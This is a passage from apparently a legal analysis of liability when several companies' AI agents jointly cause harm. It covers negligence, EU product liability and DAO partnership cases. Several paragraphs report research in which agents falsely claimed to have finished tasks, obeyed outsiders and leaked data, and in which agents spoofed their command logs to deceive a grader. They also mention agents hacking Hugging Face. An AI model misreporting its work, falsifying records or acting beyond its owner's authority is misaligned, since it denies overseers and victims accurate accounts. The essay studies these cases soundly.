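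English law has a rule for cases where the cause cannot be identified scientifically. *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) concerned workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after successive employers had all carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could establish which exposure had started the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce thinks AI's opacity might lead a court to take a similar approach to causation if it is scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened.

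The hospital can often prove causation, though, because experts can run experiments on software. Suppose firm C argues that the purchasing agent would have ignored a warning about the quote. An expert could run the agent 1,000 times without the warning and 1,000 times with it. If the agent places the order 980 times without the warning and 40 times with it, the hospital has ordinary proof of causation and does not need *Fairchild*. It might need *Fairchild* if the provider had withdrawn the model, or if the result depended on other agents that nobody could reproduce. But courts might not apply the case to a missing model, because that is a gap in the evidence rather than in scientific knowledge.

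Relying on *Fairchild* could also reduce what the hospital recovers. In 2006 the House of Lords decided that employers liable under this rule should each pay only in proportion to the risk they had created. Parliament quickly restored full liability, but only for mesothelioma. A claimant who relies on the rule in an AI case may therefore lose the share of any defendant who cannot pay.

### Dividing the $900,000

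Suppose a court finds all three firms liable and assigns 50% of the fault to firm A, 30% to firm B and 20% to firm C. Firm A is insolvent and can pay nothing.

| | All firms can pay | A insolvent, several liability | A insolvent, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A pays | $450,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Firm B pays | $270,000 | $270,000 | $540,000 |
| Firm C pays | $180,000 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
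| Hospital recovers | $900,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |

Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the hospital loses the $450,000 that firm A should have paid. Under joint and several liability, the hospital could collect the whole $900,000 from firm C, which could then claim a contribution from firm B. Firm B has 30 percent of the fault and firm C has 20 percent, so firm B should bear three fifths of the total and firm C two fifths.

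This assumes the court divides firm A's share between the other two firms, as a California appeals court did with an insolvent defendant's share in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983). If firm C could recover only firm B's original $270,000, it would be left paying $630,000 although it was only 20% at fault.

Even with the fairer split, firm A's insolvency doubles what firm C pays. The usual justification is that a careless firm should bear this risk rather than an innocent victim. That seems right, but the rule is harder on firm C than on a human subcontractor, who usually knows who else is working on a job and can refuse to join one that looks risky. Firm C's agent answered a request from firm B's agent and may never have learned that firm A was involved. If courts applied the rule often, firms like C would have good reason to buy insurance or to stop their agents from dealing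 with strangers.

How much the hospital can recover also depends on where it sues. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses like this one but has abolished it for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. In Texas, it generally applies only to a defendant that is more than 50% responsible, so firms B and C would owe $450,000 between them. English courts apply it to indivisible harm, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets them divide the damages among the defendants as they find just.

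The firms may also be able to blame the hospital. The taskforce's statement confirms that contributory negligence can reduce damages for AI harms but never eliminate them. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives the examples of a user who ignores a system's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. If the hospital's staff had dismissed an alert and the court reduced the damages by 10%, the hospital could recover $810,000 under joint and several liability, with firm B bearing $486,000 and firm C $324,000. Under several liability, the hospital would get $405,000.

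### When no firm was careless

These rules apply only to defendants who are already liable, or who at least breached a duty. Both hunters in *Summers* fired carelessly, and every employer in *Fairchild* broke its duty to its workers. In the version of the hospital's case in which every firm was careful, firm C had tested its agent and had no reason to doubt the quote, firm B's agent made sensible checks, and firm A's spending limit was reasonable for a hospital of that size. No firm was at fault, so unless strict liability applies, joint and several liability makes no difference and the hospital bears the full $900,000.

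Even in the careless version, the hospital might have a claim only against firm A, with which it has a contract. Because the loss is purely economic, a court could decide that firms B and C owed the hospital no duty to prevent it, however careless they were. With firm A insolvent, the hospital would then recover nothing.

Gabison and Xian suggest two ways American courts might help. One is that a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself if a system is very complex or opaque. The closest precedent is *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. The California Supreme Court allowed the inference against the doctors and nurses in charge of him, which left them to explain what had happened. Like the patient, the hospital in the three-company case did not know what was happening, because it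 was unaware of what the agents were doing on its behalf. But the people in *Ybarra* had all undertaken to look after the patient, whereas firms B and C had no relationship with the hospital. The firms could also rebut the inference by showing that they had taken reasonable care.

Courts could also decide that systems of several agents harm outsiders so often that using one is a risky activity, which would make the user strictly liable. Gabison and Xian compare this with putting an AI in charge of dynamite. The analogy is hard to apply to ordering surgical equipment, and American courts have generally reserved this kind of liability for physical harm.

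A contract could help more. A firm that promises a result can be liable for failing to deliver it even if it took every precaution, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to matter more than tort in most commercial disputes within an AI supply chain. The hospital could have insisted that firm A guarantee the final price. Suppliers usually try to cap such promises, however, and a guarantee from an insolvent firm is worth little. (The European Union's new product liability rules also do without proof of carelessness, but they cover different losses.)

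### Deciding which firm should answer

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, summarises the taskforce's statement as covering harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is more favourable to claimants than the taskforce's general confidence in existing law might suggest. Pinsent Masons quote the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

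Much depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of act. Firm A could easily have foreseen that a purchasing agent might spend too much, but it would have been harder to foresee that this would happen because a second company's agent had trusted a third company's quote. Firm A is therefore more likely to be liable if the court uses the broader description. Firm C is less likely to be liable than firm A under either description, since its agent only gave a price. All three firms could still defend themselves by proving that they took reasonable care.

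The hospital could also be sued, because it cannot delegate its duty to treat patients safely. If the failed order left an operating theatre without equipment and this harmed a patient, the hospital might have to compensate the patient first and then claim a contribution from the firms. In the taskforce's example, a National Health Service trust that bought a defective diagnostic tool could do the same.

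Gabison and Xian use principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone delegates work to an agent that knows more about it than they do. The principal can reduce this gap in knowledge by monitoring the agent, but monitoring costs money, and the cost rises with each additional agent. The hospital might be able to monitor firm A's agent, but it is unlikely to be able to monitor firm C's, which it did not choose and may not know about. Gabison and Xian add that a principal who deals only with the agent at the top is easier for that agent to manipulate.

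Gabison and Xian draw on a principle from law and economics, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a spending limit costs firm A $1,000, confirming every quote costs firm B $20,000, and making the pricing agent reliable for large orders costs firm C $200,000. Firm A should then pay. But firm C could also have warned its customers for almost nothing. The principle gives a clear answer only if the court knows which precautions were available, and the firms hold most of that information. Gabison and Xian want the companies to agree on their shares of liability by contract in advance, which is sensible for regular partners but difficult when the agents choose each other on the spot.

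Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, argues that current law assumes a single chain of command, with one developer, one deployer and one user. Under the component parts doctrine in American product liability, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable when somebody else builds it into a dangerous product, and the company that assembles the product is liable for the whole. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes fixed components, while agents select each other as they work. Firm A never specified firm B's agent, and firm B's agent found firm C's by itself. A court could still reasonably treat firm A as the assembler, because the firm decided what kinds of agent its own agent could hire and what checks to make first.

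Srinivasan also argues that no human authorised this combination of agents, whereas an employer is liable for an employee because it authorised the employee's work. California's AB 316 does not solve the problem, since it does not specify which of several companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The hospital may also have no record of what the agents communicated to each other, and without one it cannot show which firm's agent went wrong.

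Srinivasan lists rules that legislators could adopt to settle who pays: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would help the hospital, which knows firm A and has a contract with it. It would also give firm A a strong reason to keep good records, because firm A would need them to rebut the presumption. But firm A is insolvent in the worked example, so the presumption would be worthless unless firms B and C stayed liable as well or the law required firm A to carry insurance. The orchestrator's identity is also debatable, since firm B's agent brought in firm C's.

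In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) also puts most responsibility near the user's end of the chain, but for a different reason. Under Burgess's Promise Theory, a general account of how independent agents cooperate, whoever accepts and acts on another agent's output is responsible for doing so, because they could have refused it. Here, the logistics agent could have refused the quote and the purchasing agent the delivery plan. Burgess also says that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, and that the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service.

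As a legal rule, this would be too lenient on firm C, which knew about a defect that the others could not see. It could even leave the hospital to bear the loss. Burgess accepts that careless policies on either side could shift the blame, which brings the theory closer to ordinary negligence.

### Proving what each agent did

A court can divide fault only if it knows what happened between the agents. Srinivasan would require each handoff to have a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Suppose the record shows that firm C's agent marked its quote as valid only for orders under $50,000, and firm B's agent passed on the price without that condition. Firm C would look careful and firm B's share of the fault would rise, whereas without the record each firm could blame the other.

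English courts can help claimants when the defendant is to blame for missing evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's steward had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had wrongly failed to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that judges in such cases should assess the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Courts could treat a firm similarly if it failed in a duty to log its agent's dealings, though few firms clearly have that duty at present.

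The technology for better records already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published conventions for recording the actions of AI agents, and Google and Anthropic have published protocols that agents can use across company boundaries. But Srinivasan notes that no law requires companies to use these tools, and that even perfect logs are useless if nobody can connect an agent to a company. An entry about "logistics agent 7" does not help the hospital unless it can find out that the agent came from firm B. NIST, the American standards agency, made agent identity a priority in February 2026, but Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in August.

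Even if we know which agent sent a message, we may not know who was behind it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, long-term memory, email, the chat service Discord and wide freedom to run commands on its own virtual machine. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers trying to make them fail.

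Many attempts succeeded. Agents ran commands for people who had no connection with their owners. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email thread. Another agent was persuaded by an outsider to store a link to a list of rules that the outsider could edit. It then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. A log of that exchange would show one agent sending rules to another, and a court might never learn that an outsider controlled the rules.

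Two agents also checked a suspicious email together and correctly concluded that it was fraudulent. However, both relied on the same Discord account, which the attacker claimed to have taken over. A court could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. Records that the surrounding software makes automatically are therefore better evidence than an agent's own report of its work.

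The study documents eleven cases and does not measure how often such failures occur. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, the software had bugs, and newer models may behave differently. The study is still good evidence that such failures can happen, which is often what a claimant needs to show that a harm was foreseeable. When one agent disabled its email to protect a secret at an outsider's request, Shapira and colleagues asked whether the fault lay with the outsider, the agent, its owner, the developers of the agent software or the model's provider. A court would have to exclude the agent, but it could divide the fault among the other four as it would among firms A, B and C.

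Agents can also falsify records deliberately, as METR found in at least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts. The agents had replaced part of the system that carries out their commands, so that a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST".

All the faked entries METR saw were small tests like this one. It may have missed others, since its automated search overlooked some by the agent that had founded the message board. METR found no sign that the agents wanted to mislead human investigators as well as the grader. The steps the agents took to set up the deception remained visible in the transcripts, and the agents found no way to erase earlier entries. An expert could probably still use most of this material in court if somebody checked it carefully.

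Companies in a case like the hospital's should store logs where their agents cannot change them. When companies deal with each other, both sides can also keep a copy of each message, a safeguard that OpenAI's tests lacked. If firm B's record of a message differs from firm C's, a court knows that at least one is wrong. Matching records are much more convincing, unless the agents falsified both.

### Mapping responsibility with a graph

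*Operational Agency* proposes organising this evidence in an Operational Agency Graph. Each person, company and AI agent is a point, and arrows show who influenced whom. Every arrow has a label, such as "design choice" or "user's instruction", and a weight that reflects how much the interaction should matter for liability. The weight depends on whether the interaction pushed an agent towards a harmful goal, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the interaction reflected poor safeguards.

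The paper applies its method to the agent that copies protected material while preparing a report on market trends. It supposes that the agent's logs contained warnings of probable copyright infringement and that the developer had installed only a weak filter, so the arrow from the developer to the agent is heavy. The arrow from an innocent user is light, but the arrow from a user who told the agent to bypass access restrictions is heavy. When the agent sends out other agents to do the copying, the paper treats this as a predictable result of the developer's choices, so responsibility passes back to the developer.

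In the careless version of the hospital's case, the graph would have points for the hospital, the three firms and their three agents. The arrow from firm A to its purchasing agent might be heavy because of the missing spending limit, and the arrow from the hospital would be light. A judge could quickly see which human choices lay behind each agent's conduct, which is useful when the logs run to thousands of pages.

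However, the graph cannot show that any of those choices caused the loss. The paper expressly leaves factual causation and damages outside its framework, so the hospital would still have to prove that a spending limit would have stopped the order. The weights, which the paper allows to be scored from 1 to 5, are also matters of judgement. The paper states that they do not replace a court's fact-finding, and it gives no rule for turning them into percentages. If a court divided each firm's score by the total, scores of 5, 3 and 2 would produce the familiar shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. With scores of 5, 4 and 3, which another expert might find just as reasonable, firm C's share would rise to 25%, and it would owe another $45,000 if all the firms could pay.

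The method is also less helpful when agents belong to different companies. In the paper's example, one developer's design explains both the first agent and the agents it sends out. In the hospital's case, the arrow between the logistics agent and the pricing agent connects two firms, and neither designed the other's product. If all three firms were careful, every arrow from a firm to its agent would be light, and the graph would show a $900,000 loss with nobody clearly responsible.

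## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

From December 9, 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers, including software companies, liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if they took every precaution. It replaces a 1985 directive, which lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind. The three careful firms in the hospital's case could be liable, but only if an agent was defective and the victim suffered a kind of harm that the directive covers.

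### Start date and national laws

The directive covers products that a company places on the EU market, or first puts into use there, after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, which would have left out products launched that day. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) corrected it. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But a software update that changes what a product does and makes it more dangerous can turn it into a new product, so an agent released in 2025 could come under the new rules after such an update.

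The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by December 9. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

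Several states will probably miss the deadline. Victims there normally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. They would have to use the old national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

### Two versions of the hospital's case

Suppose the hospital is in the EU, and there are two cases. In the first, it loses $900,000 on an underpriced order, as before. In the second, it orders a surgical sealant that has to stay cold. Firm A's purchasing agent sends firm B's logistics agent the product code, the quantity and a deadline. The logistics agent looks for the cheapest delivery that will arrive in time. The request doesn't mention refrigeration, so firm C's pricing agent quotes its standard rate, which doesn't include it. The sealant arrives on time but spoiled. It fails during an operation, and a patient is permanently injured.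 All three agents worked as their makers designed them to.

To recover compensation, the patient has to show that at least one agent is a product, that it was defective, that the patient suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

The directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, including as an online service. American law has not settled whether software is a product. Under the directive, an AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own name. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business, but if firm A built its agent on such software, it would still be liable for the software's defects.

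Information is not a product, so Firm C might also argue that it supplied only information, namely a price. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim on that ground against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Firm C's argument seems weak, because the patient's complaint is about how the software behaved. The argument could still hinder claims in other cases, since much of what agents do to each other consists of sending text.

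### Why the hospital's lost money does not count

The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. The patient's injury qualifies, and the patient can also claim the resulting medical costs and lost income.

The directive does not cover the hospital's $900,000 loss. Only human beings can claim for their own losses, and the hospital is an organisation. The loss is also purely economic, and such losses are excluded in the directive's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles and help courts interpret them. A surgeon who personally owned a clinic therefore could not recover the same loss either. The hospital might also be unable to show a defect, which in the directive's sense is a lack of safety, because an agent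 that overspends may be bad at purchasing without being unsafe.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that companies that sell agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for financial losses. It gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

The hospital can still sue in contract or negligence, which the directive does not affect. If it compensates the patient and national law then transfers the patient's claim to it, it can bring that claim against the firms, but only to recover the cost of the injury, not the $900,000.

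Much of the harm that groups of agents have done so far would fall outside the directive too. Hugging Face could not claim compensation because it is a company, and the directive covers destroying data but not copying it. Tenants who overpay because of pricing software lose only money, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

### Whether any agent was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. As in American law, the firms can be liable even if their agents worked as designed. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the "reasonably foreseeable effect" on the product from other products that people can be expected to use with it. The recitals give the example of devices in a smart home.

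This gives the patient a good argument against firm A, which sells its agent to hospitals knowing that the agent will deal with other companies' agents. Those agents may have only the information the purchasing agent gives them, and it seems reasonable to expect a hospital's purchasing agent to mention that a medical product has to stay cold. The case against firm B is weaker, though its agent could perhaps have looked up the product code. It is hard to call firm C's agent unsafe, because it accurately priced the service firm B's agent requested. So although the injury seems to come from the agents' combined actions, a court could find that one or two of them were defective.

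The patient could also cite a recital under which a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Read broadly, the recital covers any agent that behaves unexpectedly when it interacts with other agents. The firms would answer that the passage is about products that learn or gain new features after sale, and that their agents had done neither.

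The firms can also rely on the wording of the articles, which require the claimant to prove that a particular product was defective. No article deals with several safe products that are dangerous together. The provision on other products covers only their reasonably foreseeable effects on the product under examination. Firm C could say it had no reason to expect that a request for a quote came from a hospital through an intermediary. The patient also can't prove a defect just by showing that firm A later released a version that asks about refrigeration.

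The patient's reading seems better where the interaction was foreseeable. If a manufacturer could test its agent alone and ignore the agents it was built to deal with, the provision on other products would achieve very little. But suppose a rumour of a sealant shortage reaches the purchasing agents of 200 hospitals, and each orders two extra weeks' supply. Stocks run out, and a patient dies at a hospital that ordered a day late. Each order is sensible for the hospital that placed it, and the agents are competing for supplies, not working together. It would be hard to call any one agent defective, so this patient's family would probably have no claim under the directive.

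The maker of a defective agent can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the firm itself knew, and it covers the whole period in which the firm controls the product, for instance through updates. Studies such as *Agents of Chaos* and the reports on the Hugging Face attack make it harder to argue that nobody could have known about failures between agents, though a particular failure between three companies' agents might still have been undiscoverable. Finland's draft law does not allow this defence, while Germany and several other states keep it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

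### Treating the other agents as components

The patient may not need to find a separate defect in each agent if firm B's and firm C's agents count as components of firm A's product. A component can be software or a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it connected to its product or allowed somebody else to connect.

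If firm A sold a complete ordering and delivery service with the other two agents built in, a court could judge the safety of the whole service. The failure to pass on the storage requirement would then be a defect in firm A's product, wherever in the chain it occurred. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule for harm that only a combination of agents can cause.

The law is less clear if the agents found each other online. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. Firm A would argue that it did no more than this. The patient could reply that the directive also covers connections the manufacturer makes itself, and that firm A's own agent contacted firm B's while running on firm A's servers. Courts have not yet decided whether an agent's choice of partner counts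 as the manufacturer's choice. The patient's argument is fairly strong, because firm A's software made the connection and no customer was involved.

If it fails, the patient can still sue firms B and C separately, because each firm's agent is itself a product. The company that supplied the underlying AI model could also be liable if the model was defective. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the patient cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, a distributor of the agent is liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. This rule would help if the agent was bought through a reseller, but an agent that another agent found on the internet may have had no distributor.

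### Evidence and presumptions

The patient knows almost nothing about what the agents did. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order a firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The firm may have to compile its records in a form a non-expert can follow. If the firm does not comply with the order, the court presumes that its product was defective. But each firm holds only part of the record, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so the patient would do best to sue all three firms.

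The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. In technically complex cases, a broader presumption applies if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the patient does not have to explain how an AI system works inside. The firms can rebut all these presumptions. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the broader presumption easier to use, which may conflict with the directive's general ban on stricter or more lenient national rules.

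The presumptions help less when the patient can't tell which agent was at fault. Suppose an expert reads all three firms' logs and is 90% sure that exactly one agent was defective, but thinks each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 30% chance of being defective. The directive does not define "likely". If a court takes it to mean more likely than not, the patient loses against all three firms, even though a defective product very probably caused the injury. A rule like the one in *Summers v. Tice* would not easily solve this, because both hunters in that case had been careless, whereas two of these three firms may have sold safe agents.

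If two or more agents were defective, their makers are jointly and severally liable, much as they would be at common law. The patient recovers in full even if a nurse should have noticed that the sealant was warm, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the makers' liability. The firms cannot exclude their liability to the patient in their terms of service. If a small software company's program becomes part of a larger product, the company can agree with the product's maker that it will not have to reimburse the maker, but the patient can still sue the company. These rules apply only to firms whose own agents were defective.

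### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Companies as well as individuals could have used it to claim for any type of loss that national law compensates. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care had influenced an AI system's output, if the claimant proved the breach and the influence was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss.

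The proposal would have helped the hospital a little if firm C had been careless. The hospital could have relied on the presumption to connect that carelessness with the bad quote, but it would still have had to trace its loss from the quote through two other companies' agents. If all three firms had been careful, the proposal would not have helped at all. It also would not have changed national limits on recovering purely economic loss, which are strict in countries such as Germany.

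The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in commercial use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

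### Why the AI Act does not compensate victims

The AI Act is a safety law whose main duties fall on the providers and professional deployers of AI systems. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make sure it keeps logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules. Victims can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives them no right to damages. Stanciuc notes that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. Any resulting fine would not compensate Hugging Face.

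A breach of the AI Act could still help the patient under the Product Liability Directive. If an agent violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court would presume that the agent was defective. But the strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, and an agent that orders hospital supplies probably isn't one. Under the AI Act, each of the three firms would be the provider of its own agent, but none would have a provider's duties for the whole group unless one of them marketed the agents as a single system. The hospital, as the deployer, would not normally be liable under the directive unless it had substantially modified the agent.

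## Ooki DAO: when courts treat scattered participants as one organisation

The EU's product rules mostly apply to each maker's product separately. By contrast, several American courts have let plaintiffs treat the participants in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) as one organisation, even though the participants are often strangers and nobody formed a company.

A DAO is a group of people who control software by voting. The software runs on a blockchain, a public record maintained by many computers, and people vote using digital tokens, which they can buy and sell. Token holders can typically propose changes to the software or vote to spend money from a shared treasury. A DAO may have no directors, office or list of members.

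A group of AI agents with many owners has a similar structure. Each participant controls only a small part of what the group does, software carries out the group's actions, and a victim may find nobody in charge. But people who buy voting tokens generally know they are joining a shared project, while an agent's owner may not know that the other agents exist.

### How a regulator sued a group with no address

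Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded a company called bZeroX, which ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company had not registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, or checked its customers' identities, as the law required. In August 2021 bZeroX handed control of the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders could change the code, suspend trading and direct funds. Kistner said on a public call that the founders would be unable to do anything if regulators asked them to comply, "because we've given it all to the community".

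In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders and sued the DAO. According to the law firm Skadden (2022), the complaint counted only token holders who had voted on governance as members. To serve the DAO, meaning to formally deliver the lawsuit to it, the agency used the help chat box on the DAO's website and its online forum, where a post discussing the case soon appeared. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, objected in its *Amicus Brief re. CFTC v. Ooki DAO #1* that this violated due process. When the CFTC mentioned at a hearing that both founders held tokens, Judge William Orrick ordered it to serve them too.

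Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the service in December 2022 (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*). He first had to decide whether the DAO could be sued at all. California law allows lawsuits against an unincorporated association, which is a group of two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Courts also consider whether the group uses a common name and whether fairness requires the law to recognise it.

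Orrick reasoned that the CFTC was suing the token holders who governed the software, rejecting the argument that a DAO is a technology and that suing it is like suing the internet. In his view, the holders had consented to be part of the group, because anyone who did not want a say could have sold their tokens. They shared the purpose of governing the DAO, and even those who never voted seemed to him to share it. He also thought it fair to treat the DAO as an organisation, because the platform was allegedly illegal and "someone must be responsible".

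That last reason is the weakest, because a victim's need for a defendant does not show that a group exists. Any finding that one exists must rest mainly on the other parts of the test.

The Californian definition also requires a lawful purpose, so a group that sets out to commit crimes could be harder to sue under it than one that breaks the law while doing something legitimate. California courts have refused to treat street gangs as associations because their purposes were criminal. Orrick distinguished Ooki DAO from the gangs because running a trading platform is lawful if the operator follows the rules. The federal definition does not require a lawful purpose, and plaintiffs enforcing a federal statute can use it.

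Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer, Jason Civalleri, who explained that anyone who appeared would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), taking the CFTC's factual allegations as true. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, imposed a penalty of $643,542 ($214,514 for each of three violations), and ordered the removal of the DAO's website.

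The CFTC (2023) called the decision precedent-setting. DL News' *Feds grab win against Ooki DAO* notes that a default judgment does not bind other courts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also entered judgment against Ooki DAO alone, so it did not order any token holder to pay. In a separate order, the CFTC had already found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations, but whether an ordinary holder would owe anything remained open.

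### When token holders become partners

A lawsuit over a theft put token holders at much greater risk. In November 2021 a hacker emailed an infected Word document to one of the DAO's developers. Opening it exposed the developer's private key, which gave access to customers' funds on two of the three blockchains the software used. The hacker took about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the victims said it would take thousands of years to repay them in full.

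Nineteen people who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in the US District Court for the Southern District of California. They argued that the DAO's token holders had formed a general partnership. Under California law, two or more persons form a general partnership when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they do not intend to. Each partner is jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts. Courts look at whether the supposed partners could help manage the business, shared its profits and losses, and contributed money, property or services.

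Judge Larry Burns found the argument plausible. Holders could vote on how the DAO spent its treasury, including on payments to themselves, and it did not matter that each had only limited control. The defendants argued that making every holder liable without limit would radically expand partnership law. Burns disagreed, noting that the people who set up the DAO had chosen not to register it as a company with limited liability.

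Partnership law can supply more defendants, but the victims still had to allege that the partnership had done something wrong. Because their loss was purely economic, the DAO could owe them a duty of care only if it had a special relationship with them. Burns found enough to suggest one, since the victims were customers, the developers had assured users that their money was safe, and hackers had already struck three times in 2020. The hospital would find it harder to show a special relationship with firms B and C.

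Burns let the case continue against Kistner and two investment firms, Hashed and AGE, although both firms denied having held tokens. He dismissed the claims against two of the founders' companies because the plaintiffs did not allege that either had held tokens or helped to manage the DAO. He also dismissed the claim against Bean, who had too little contact with California for the court to have power over him. A victim may therefore be unable to sue a liable partner locally, which would be a serious obstacle if the owners of a group of agents lived in a dozen countries.

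The defendants also suggested that some of the victims might be partners. The victims had alleged only that none of them held "meaningful stakes" in the token, which could mean that some held a few tokens. Burns accepted that, on the victims' own theory, anyone who held tokens at the relevant time was liable for the whole loss. But it was not clear that any of the nineteen had held tokens then, so he left the point for later.

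### A narrower test in the Lido case

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered a claim against a much larger organisation. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency and puts it up as a deposit, or "stake", to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. It keeps 5% of the rewards this earns. Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 Lido tokens and claimed that Lido should have registered them as securities. Since the three founders were abroad or hard to locate, he also sued four investment firms as partners in Lido.

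Dolphin, a company that disclaimed any connection with Lido, argued that Lido was just software running without human management. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because Lido allegedly had a treasury, held votes and employed more than 70 people. The argument would be much stronger for an emergent group of AI agents, which may have no treasury, votes or employees.

Samuels argued that the partners were only those token holders able to participate meaningfully in running the business. Chhabria found this plausible for Paradigm, which had bought a tenth of all the tokens and allegedly guided Lido's development, and for Andreessen Horowitz, which had spent $70 million on tokens and said it would take part in governance. He considered Dragonfly a closer call, but found the claim plausible because Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for a proposal to sell it more. He dismissed the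 claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint did not allege that it had done more than buy tokens and praise Lido.

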